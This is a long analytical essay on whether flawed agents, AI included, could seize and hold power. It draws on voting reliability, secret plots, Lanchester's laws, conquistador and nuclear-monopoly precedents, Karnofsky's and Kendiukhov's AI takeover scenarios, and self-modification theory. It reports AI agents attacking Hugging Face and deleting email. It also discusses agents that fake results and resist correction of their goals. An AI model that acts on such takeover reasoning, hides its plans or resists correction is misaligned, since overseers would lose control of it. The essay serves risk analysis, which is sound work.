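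When nobody can check a step directly, several copies of the agent can do it and take a vote. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that engineers could build reliable machines out of unreliable parts in this way, provided the parts fail independently and not too often. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of this is

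3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises to about 97%. For 10,000 steps it is only about 5%, but a majority of five would raise it to about 91%.

Voting works far less well when the copies make the same mistakes. If one in five of each copy's errors is shared by all three, the majority is wrong about 0.22% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps drops to about 80%. If all errors are shared, the chance is 37%, the same as with one copy. Three copies of the Go program KataGo would presumably misjudge a ring of stones in much the same way, so voting would not correct the error. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting reduces variance but not bias.

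### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used language models and voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the puzzle into single moves, asked for several answers to each, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. The system finished the puzzle without error.

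The chance of success depends heavily on the size of the required lead. Suppose each answer is wrong 0.2% of the time and all wrong answers to a question agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. The probability that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is then about (0.002/0.998)ᵏ. Raising the required lead from two votes to three would increase the chance of completing all the moves correctly from 1.5% to about 99%.

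A few moves needed many more votes than others, which suggests that the model's errors on them were not independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by "red-flagging", or discarding answers that showed signs of confusion, such as the wrong format, before counting votes.

The puzzle is unusually easy to divide up. A known rule gives the correct move in every position, the position contains all the information the player needs, and the disks don't react to the player's moves. Votes are easy to count because two correct answers are identical. But if three advisers draft a strategy for an election, their drafts will all differ, and a majority may share the same wrong idea about voters. The campaign may not learn about the mistake until election day. Voting and checking can therefore make an agent very reliable at the technical parts of a plan without helping much with the parts that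 depend on judgement.

### Plans that allow only one attempt

If a plan succeeds 37% of the time and the agent can try it five times, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent. A company whose product fails can often launch another. People who try to overthrow a government rarely get another attempt if they fail, so their chance of success stays at about 37%.

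METR's tasks are weak evidence about attempts of this kind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes that none of its tasks involves other autonomous agents and very few penalize a mistake. An agent that can run its code, read the error message and try again may have a long time horizon on such tasks and still be unable to carry out a much shorter plan in secret.

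Secrecy also limits the use of redundancy. A plot that takes 30 actions, each with a 2% chance of exposing it, has about a 55% chance of remaining undetected to the end. If the plotters carry out every action three times in case one attempt fails, they create 90 chances of exposure, and that probability falls to about 16%. They would do better to have three people check each decision in private and then act once. An unreliable agent can make its decisions more dependable this way, but it can't take back an action that has already alerted its rivals.

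Such an agent therefore has a reason to prefer plans whose failures look harmless. A bidder who fails to buy a company has done nothing illegal and can bid again next year. An agent needs secret plots less as it gains power, because rivals who discover its plans may be unable to stop them.

### How far ahead planning pays

Even an agent that carries out every step correctly can fail because the world changes in ways it didn't foresee. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that this limits what superior intelligence can achieve over long periods. Large societies are chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences now can lead to very different outcomes later. A clever forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but beyond some point the forecaster can do no better than the rule.

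Extra skill adds little foresight in a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, for example, a forecaster needs measurements twice as precise to see each additional month ahead. Measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only about 3.3 months, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by about ten months.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human with good AI advisers. They conclude that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would face people aided by powerful short-term AI, and probably wouldn't overpower them.

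Barak and Edelman argue that if long-range decisions rewarded the kind of intelligence that tests measure, leaders would come from the very top of the range. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above it, although the executives earned three times as much.

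The same data partly support the opposite view. Executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees to about 0.6 at medium-sized firms. Boards also choose executives for other qualities, such as experience and the ability to win people's trust. Differences among Swedish men can't show what a far more capable reasoner would achieve.

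Barak and Edelman also expect long-range planning to be hard to train. A system rewarded only at the end learns little if it usually hits a dead end first. With a 1% risk of a dead end at each step, only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts would reach the reward. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had had little success outside games. It has since made AI much better at coding and mathematics. But programs can check answers in those fields automatically and quickly, so this progress fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that short-term training would work.

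### Gathering options instead of predicting events

Their argument is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of correct predictions. An agent can also prepare for a future it can't predict by gathering things that are useful in most circumstances, such as money, allies, information and computing power, and deciding later how to use them.

Suppose one of ten new technologies will turn out to be worth €100 million, but nobody can tell which. An investor who picks one at random gets an average of €10 million. A second investor keeps enough cash in reserve to buy into whichever technology succeeds. This costs €20 million in total, leaving €80 million. Someone who could foresee the winner would get €100 million, so the second investor gets 80% as much without having to predict which technology will succeed.

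Having several routes to a goal also changes how errors combine. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the plan works only 11% of the time. If an agent has ten independent routes to its goal, each with only a 20% chance of success, at least one will work 89% of the time. An agent too unreliable to carry out the ten-step plan may therefore still reach its goal if it has enough alternatives, though a rival or accident that blocks several routes at once would reduce its chances.

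Using an option requires noticing an opportunity and acting on it quickly. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage in this kind of short-range work. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent a capable agent from gaining power over the long run, even if it can't plan every step in advance.

People can gather options too, and Barak and Edelman could reply that humans with good AI advisers would do so just as well. Who gains more would then depend on each side's starting resources and how fast it can act. Keeping options open also costs money, which is wasted if the agent never uses them. Finally, large reserves are hard to hide, so rivals who see an agent collecting money and allies may unite against it before it has decided how to use those resources.

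## Gaining power through numbers, resources and weak opposition

An agent with plenty of soldiers, money or allies can win while wasting many of them. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 how far numbers can make up for poor fighting. In his best-known model, a force whose soldiers are a quarter as effective as the enemy's needs only twice as many to be an even match.

### Why numbers count twice

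Two forces, Red and Green, shoot at each other until one has no soldiers left. R and G are their numbers at any moment, and r and g are the number of enemies that each Red or Green soldier puts out of action per minute. As MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains, each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

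rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so Green must run out of soldiers first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its number of soldiers. The number is squared because doubling a force doubles the damage it does and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

A force's strength is just its effectiveness times its numbers when soldiers fight hand to hand, so that extra soldiers have to wait their turn, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. This is Lanchester's linear law. The table shows how many soldiers a less effective force needs per enemy soldier to be evenly matched.

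| Effectiveness per soldier, compared with the enemy | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/9 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 100 |

The square law assumes that all soldiers can shoot at the enemy from the start, that their effectiveness never changes, and that nobody hides, retreats or brings up reserves. Good commanders try to make these assumptions false. In an example adapted from MacKay, 2,000 Reds face 1,000 Greens who are three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the Reds win and have 1,000 soldiers left. But if the Greens can fight 1,000 Reds at a time, they win both battles and have about 577 soldiers left.

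A smaller force needs a clever plan to win, whereas a larger one only has to stay together and attack with everything it has. Superior numbers therefore reduce how much good judgement a side needs, though a commander can still lose the advantage by foolishly splitting the army.

### How well the law fits real fights

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) describes a reanalysis of the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. The square law explained 99.4% of the variation in the data, but the linear law explained 90.3%, so a good fit is weak evidence for either law. At Kursk, a huge tank battle in 1943, the basic laws failed. This doesn't surprise MacKay, because armies in a constant, tactically blind slaughter rarely keep accurate daily records, and a well-recorded battle is more likely to be a series of small engagements.

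MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles, which implies that a force's strength grows with its numbers to the power of about 0.7 instead of 2. On that estimate, a force a quarter as effective as its enemy would need about seven times the numbers to match it. Other battles give very different exponents, and MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

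Numbers also help animals that fight in groups. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026) reviewed quantitative studies and found that larger groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are one of the few exceptions. Their larger groups spread out more, and more spread-out groups are less likely to win. In the paper's mathematical model, such coordination costs can completely cancel the advantage of numbers.

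The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that even the most talented general of his day would find it very difficult to beat an enemy with twice his strength, though the Spanish conquest of Mexico seems to be a counterexample.

### Who conquered Mexico

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues from three cases that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly. In one of them, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Kokotajlo admitted he wasn't a historian, but said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

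The 500 men fought alongside a much larger native army. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors made the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the Spaniards were only about 1% of their side. The historian Matthew Restall emphasises in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. An article on Oxford University Press's blog likewise calls the siege of Tenochtitlan a Mexican tragedy rather than a Spanish military action. It adds that Nahuas, the people of central Mexico, returned in large numbers to join the siege once the defenders had to retreat.

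A small contingent can still decide a battle between otherwise equal armies. Suppose two armies of 100,000 fight under the square law, and 1,000 soldiers on one side are ten times as effective as everyone else. That side's average effectiveness is 1.09 times the enemy's. Under MacKay's formula for mixed forces, it wins with about 29,000 soldiers left, but it would lose without those 1,000.

### Weapons, disease and cunning

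Spanish weapons were better, but historians disagree about how much they mattered. HistoryNet notes that the quilted cotton armour of Cortés's opponents absorbed blows so well that many Spaniards later adopted it, though it couldn't stop Spanish projectiles at close range. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have taken over Mexico. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Restall accepts that weapons played some part but regards the claim that they explain everything as a modern version of an old myth of European superiority.

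Restall puts epidemic disease first among five factors that together explain the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo gives it less weight, because smallpox struck the capital only after Cortés had fled, and it killed his allies too. But most of the Spaniards were probably immune from earlier infection, and the disease killed the new Aztec emperor within months of his taking power. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. If so, the case shows only that a small force can take over a society that is already in turmoil.

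Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors also had better strategic and diplomatic judgement, which they had learned from earlier conquests. But Restall considers it a myth that the Aztecs lost to superior cunning, according to ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous affairs. The Aztecs were themselves experienced in diplomacy and power politics, and he blames their defeat on disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. The story that they mistook the Spaniards for gods is also weak evidence of poor judgement, because one of the first people to put it in print, in 1552, had never been to the Americas, as Camilla Townsend notes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003).

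Cortés and his men also made terrible mistakes. Cortés had set out in defiance of the governor of Cuba, so he could not safely withdraw when warriors from the city-state of Tlaxcala attacked him. HistoryNet says he would probably have faced execution. In 1520 he left the Aztec capital to fight a force that the governor had sent to arrest him, and the men he left behind massacred Aztec nobles, which provoked a citywide uprising. About 600 Spaniards, more than Cortés had originally landed with, and several thousand of their Tlaxcalan allies died as they fled the city. A Macmillan history textbook says many of the dead were weighed down with gold. A few weeks before the city fell, the Spaniards rashly attacked its main market and suffered their worst defeat since that flight.

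Cortés and his men survived the disaster of 1520 largely because Tlaxcala took them in. *The Reconquest of Mexico* (Fitch, 2004) describes how they first had to buy food and water there with the gold they had saved, until Tlaxcala's leaders came to meet them. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed them, but they wanted help against the Aztecs. The support of this strong ally let Cortés recover from a blunder that would otherwise have ended his expedition.

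Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor had sent to arrest Cortés, was less lucky when he led his own expedition into Florida in 1528. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived. Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick his successful cases, because the conquerors came from the same small region at the same time and had few failures. Failures like Narváez's weaken that argument.

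### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and the effects of a civil war that the emperor Atahualpa had just won. Pizarro asked for a peaceful meeting, ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. Atahualpa's misjudgement in agreeing to meet mattered a great deal, because his commanders then hesitated to attack for fear that he would die.

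Even so, the conquest took 40 years. A later emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards also fought each other, and in 1541 some of them killed Pizarro. In Mexico, the Spanish crown took the government away from Cortés. Both men gained enormous power while reasoning imperfectly, but neither kept it.

Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third example, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century. He usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers, together with local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Neither disease nor civil war explains his success. Kokotajlo thinks the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, and useful experience from a century of building forts along the African coast.

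Holding ports falls well short of dominance, however. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful non-Western states. A review of his book *Empires of the Weak* in Asian Review of Books says Europeans in Asia often held their ports only because the local ruler allowed it. The Portuguese failed in North Africa, where they committed huge amounts of men and money. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea trade route.

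Sharman may understate what sea power could achieve, since Portuguese ships could attack a port and leave before a larger army arrived. But Afonso's victories fit Sharman's explanation fairly well. The great land empires had little reason to fight hard for a few harbours, so Afonso rarely faced their full strength.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not try to use them to take control of the world, although some people wanted it to use its lead more forcefully. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any nation outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the facilities of any that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it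 accepted international control of nuclear weapons.

The government chose a milder course. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans kept their weapons.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, but its arsenal was weak. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, when only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. Meanwhile its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet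 industry. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

The United States probably lacked a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, for most of its nuclear monopoly. Its stockpile was growing quickly by 1949, but American leaders misjudged how long the monopoly would last. That July, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953; the first Soviet test came a month later.

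### Whether restraint is a mistake

Even a group with a decisive advantage may not use it. Bostrom gives several reasons in *Superintelligence*. The group may doubt that its advantage is real or that it will like the results of using it. Its members may disagree. They may not want to gamble what they already have, or may follow rules that forbid conquest.

American leaders had grounds for all of these. They had good reason to doubt that bombing would bring victory. Their mistaken forecast of the Soviet bomb may have made waiting look safer than it was, but the mistake doesn't show that they were irrational.

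A perfectly rational agent can also be cautious about gambles. Bostrom observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. On average the gamble neither gains nor loses territory, so a state that valued every square kilometre equally would be indifferent. But most people care far more about keeping their country than about acquiring nine others. Suppose a government gives world control a utility of 100, its present position 80 and ruin 0. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 80%. If it expects a rival's new weapons to reduce the value of its present position to 50, the threshold drops to 50%, which is roughly how advocates of preventive war reasoned.

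Rules against conquest may express what people want. A government that thinks killing millions of people is wrong doesn't fail to achieve its goals when it refuses to kill them. A group whose members disagree is more plausibly irrational, since it may miss an opportunity even though almost all of them would have preferred some definite plan to doing nothing. But disagreement can also stop a disastrous plan.

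An agent's failure to use its power is therefore poor evidence that it was too irrational to win. Bostrom adds that an AI might lack these human restraints. If it valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last, for instance, it would accept gambles that most governments would refuse.

### Millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could take over without being far more intelligent than any human, although many discussions of AI takeover assume that they would be. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using published estimates of both amounts, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, or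 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more computers.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a smaller number but also accounts for speed. He expects the resources used to train a model to be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do as much thinking in a day as 10 to 100 million people, though he notes that the physical world may respond too slowly for them to use all that speed.

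Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems have human-like skills and coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He leaves open why they would do this, and argues that they could win if they did. He responds to the objection that people could switch off the computers by saying that a large population of AIs could probably find human allies, acquire property and make attacking them too damaging. Rival AIs owned by different companies wouldn't restore the balance of power if they all joined the same side.

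Kokotajlo also expects alliances to matter more than a war of robots against humans. He imagines people with AI advisers fighting other people, and the advisers ending up in charge. The conquest of Mexico only partly supports this. The Tlaxcalans could judge for themselves how useful the Spaniards were, and they had no comparable helpers. People facing an AI might have other AI systems on their side, as Barak and Edelman expect.

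The vervet monkey example also suggests that a hundred million workers add little strength if they can't act together. Copies of one AI might coordinate more easily than monkeys or people because they share the same training, but they would share many blind spots too. Random errors of the kind Hägele and colleagues expect would also make a joint takeover less likely.

### When the defenders are careless

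In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov argues that most stories about AI takeover assume a reasonably competent defence, and so need an extremely capable attacker. Although ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he focuses mainly on systems only slightly better than people at the relevant tasks. A well-organised civilisation would catch and contain such systems, but he thinks ours might not.

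His evidence comes mostly from mishaps at AI companies. At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the sign of a training reward, so the system learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and didn't notice until training was over. At Meta, an executive in charge of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages.

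Kendiukhov expects similar failures on a larger scale. Officials might order a company to drop its safety measures because they slow deployment, or companies might skip a precaution that raises costs by 2%. Some people might openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable, so the AI would not need to deceive anyone.

These examples show that skilled organisations make elementary mistakes, but none of the mistakes threatened a company's survival. People often take more care once a danger is obvious, and a list of failures leaves out the times when precautions worked. Still, a careless opponent gives away head starts, and the chess odds matches showed how much a head start can help against a stronger player.

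### Warnings, and disruption without control

A weak attacker is likely to fail several times before it succeeds, and each failure can alert the defenders. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay hopes for a near miss that does enough damage to make organisations much more careful. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, where quiet people can very quickly start fighting openly once they see a chance of winning together.

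The value of a warning depends on how the defenders respond. Suppose each takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of provoking a response that prevents further attempts. The attacker then has about a 21% chance of eventually succeeding. If the defenders are so careless that the chance of such a response is only 2%, the attacker's chance of eventual success rises to about 72%, even though it is no more capable than before.

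In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation METR published the next month. The agents gained access but no lasting control. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible, and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

Getting into a system, or even wrecking it, doesn't amount to ruling the people who depend on it. Philosophers distinguish the power to do something from power over others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for empowering AI to disempower humans. An AI that shut down a country's electricity would reduce what its people could do, but it couldn't make them build a railway or hand over their factories. To do that, it would need ways to give orders, check that people obeyed,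 and punish or reward them.

A crude attacker may also destroy what it needs. Another commenter on Kendiukhov's essay imagines AI programs that are good at fraud and hacking but bad at writing secure software. They fill the internet with scams and faulty code until it is almost unusable. People go back to paper, chip production mostly stops, and large AI projects become impossible. The programs do enormous harm but end up with less power than they started with.

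Disruption is a more serious threat if someone is ready to exploit it, or if the attacker wants only destruction, not control. Pizarro arrived in time to take advantage of the epidemic and civil war that had weakened the Inca empire, though he had started neither.

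## Keeping goals fixed through self-modification and succession

An agent that defeats every rival can still fail to secure its goal, because it will keep changing after it wins control. It may learn, rewrite its own program, hand work to subordinates, or die and leave everything to an heir. Each time, the next decision falls to a slightly different agent, which may use the power to pursue a different goal.

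### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose a ruler wants to preserve a forest, and a doctor offers a drug that would make the ruler prefer farmland. The ruler wouldn't regret taking the drug afterward, but by the ruler's present standards it would be a mistake, because the forest would be gone.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all AI systems that improve themselves will protect their utility functions, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. He also discusses exceptions, such as an agent giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms its other goals, so that rivals believe its threats.

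### When self-modification is harmless

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy it will follow in the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations, so adopting a new one can represent anything from editing a line of code to building a replacement.

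Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it judges its options. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a program and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command would change its utility function so that every situation counts as perfect. They compare three types of agent:

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how the command would change its play? | What it does |
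|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Types the command |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | May type it, since it sees no harm |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Keeps playing chess |

The realistic agent sees that its future self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out perfectly rational, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. The proof considers a possible successor that would act worse than the agent after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, adopting that successor would lower its expected utility, which a perfectly rational agent never does. Any successor it does adopt is therefore just as good, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice of successor. The agent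 can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same decisions.

The theorem also assumes that nothing in the world responds to the modification itself, so it does not cover Omohundro's vengeful agent, which changes its goal because its rivals will notice.

Even a realistic agent may cheat in other ways. It could keep its goal but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. The agent will also resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it may switch off the learning, since further learning could change what it values.

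### How small errors of choice can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent falls slightly short of perfect rationality. The agent in their model gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and, like the investors in the market models, has a discount factor γ. Its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

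They consider four imperfections and calculate the largest loss each could cause. The loss at step t is the difference between what the agent could still get from then on and what it will get. The last two columns show the loss for an error ε of 0.01, except in the last row, where the error is the gap between the agent's discount factor and a correct one of 0.99.

| Imperfection | What the error means | Worst-case loss | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
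|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices | The agent's choice is worth up to ε less than the best one | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 | 0.01 at step 1, 100 from step 918 |
| Wrong utilities | The utility of a step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | The probability of what the agent observes next is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.7 | 99.5 |
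| Wrong discounting | The agent's γ is below the correct factor γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 87 | 0 |

Only the first loss grows with time. An agent with this imperfection may choose a successor that loses up to 0.01 in value, measured from the start. But if the discount factor γ is 0.9, a loss at step t is multiplied by 0.9^(t−1) when measured from the start, so the loss the agent may accept grows by 11% per step. By step 67 it has reached 10, the most the agent can lose.

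For example, the agent could adopt a series of successors that work perfectly for 66 steps and achieve nothing after that. Measured from the first step, this plan loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, so the agent may accept it. By contrast, an agent that can't modify itself, and whose policy loses at most 0.01 in any situation, would still lose at most 0.01 at step 67.

Greater accuracy postpones the collapse only slightly. Reducing the error tenfold delays the worst case by about 22 steps if γ is 0.9, and by about 229 if γ is 0.99.

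The other three losses don't grow, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to it. Each successor is optimal according to the same slightly wrong beliefs or utilities, so the original mistake persists but no new ones accumulate.

A constant loss can be large. Suppose a machine yields a utility of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterward. Careful use never breaks it, but careless use has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that puts both risks at 1% is off by only 0.01 in each case, but it has no reason to prefer careful use. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the expected discounted utility of careless use is about a third of that of careful use.

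Impatience can be just as harmful. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by success forever, because it values the first at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With the correct factor of 0.99, the values are 6.8 and 93.2. An agent whose goals never drift can therefore make the same error consistently and, starting at the first step, lose most of what it wanted.

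### How much the worst case matters

An agent that cares little about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standards when its successors fail at step 67. Similarly, the impatient investor lost nearly all influence over the market but consumed early, as it wanted to. Tětek and colleagues point out that the deterioration is a serious problem if the agent's makers care about the long run and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

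The bound also describes a worst case, which may not be likely. An agent need not concentrate all its permitted error in a future collapse, and small random mistakes would usually be scattered over many steps. Tětek and colleagues accept that an analysis of random errors might look quite different, but they study the worst case because people would want guarantees about a powerful system. Because the bound is an average, it can also hide rare disasters. If γ is 0.9, an agent can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that its successor fails completely right away, since this lowers its expected utility by no more than 0.01.

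Another objection is that the agent in the model can turn itself into almost anything in a single step. A real agent has less freedom, but Tětek and colleagues suspect that many small changes could eventually add up to a complete one. Their model also separates changes to the agent from actions in the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it has to reason about. Such an agent can find it hard to distinguish modifying itself from acting on the world, since some actions do both, as when a ruler founds a school for future officials.

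The model leaves out correction by others, which could make the greatest difference. If someone restored the agent's original policy every 20 steps, with γ at 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the worst-case loss would never exceed about 0.07, provided the agent did no irreversible damage between resets. But nobody can force a dominant agent to accept a correction, and an agent whose goal has drifted would want to prevent one. A dominant agent would therefore have to set up the safeguards itself, before its goal drifts.

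Researchers are working on such safeguards. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI system that can change only a small add-on and some of the software around it, while the main model stays fixed. Each change must pass a statistical check, and all the checks share one fixed allowance for error. The allowance therefore doesn't grow with each generation, whereas it does in Tětek and colleagues' worst case. But the checks can only select among things the fixed model could already do. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with every change. However, proofs are hard to use when the new version is a better reasoner than the old one.

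### Trusting a successor one can't predict

An agent often wants a successor that can think of things it can't. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call the problem of reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. The agent can't predict a smarter successor's every move, or it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to judge the successor in more general terms. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids this problem only because it can work out what any successor would do in any situation.

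People already make such judgements about machines. An online article, also called *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to formalize this kind of trust in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action only if they can prove from a fixed set of axioms that it is acceptable. They wanted such an agent to approve a successor similar to itself, which would then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

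The agent doesn't know what its successor will prove, so it would like to reason that any action the successor proves safe is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out when both use the same axioms. Löb showed that if the axioms prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", they already prove X. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's proof of X only if its own axioms prove X, but it built the successor to go beyond what it could work out itself.

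The agent also can't just add a rule that everything it proves is true. Such a rule would imply that if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the axioms would then prove that 0 = 1. Every other statement follows from this contradiction, including the statement that any given action is safe.

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, since stronger axioms can prove weaker ones reliable. But that successor can trust only an agent with still weaker axioms. If there are ten levels of axioms below the first agent's, there can be at most ten generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

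Most real agents don't wait for proof that a successor will be faithful. According to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real-world agents would act entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, a point they credit to Stuart Armstrong. An agent that is 99% sure its successor will be faithful can hand over power without contradiction. But the remaining doubt adds up over many successions, as it does over the steps of a long plan.

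Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its successor if it wouldn't prefer to change the successor when given the chance. Agents often fail this test even if their goals never change. For example, a ruler who threatens retaliation that would also hurt them may expect to back down when the time comes, and so would like to modify their future self. Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which is designed to avoid this problem by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

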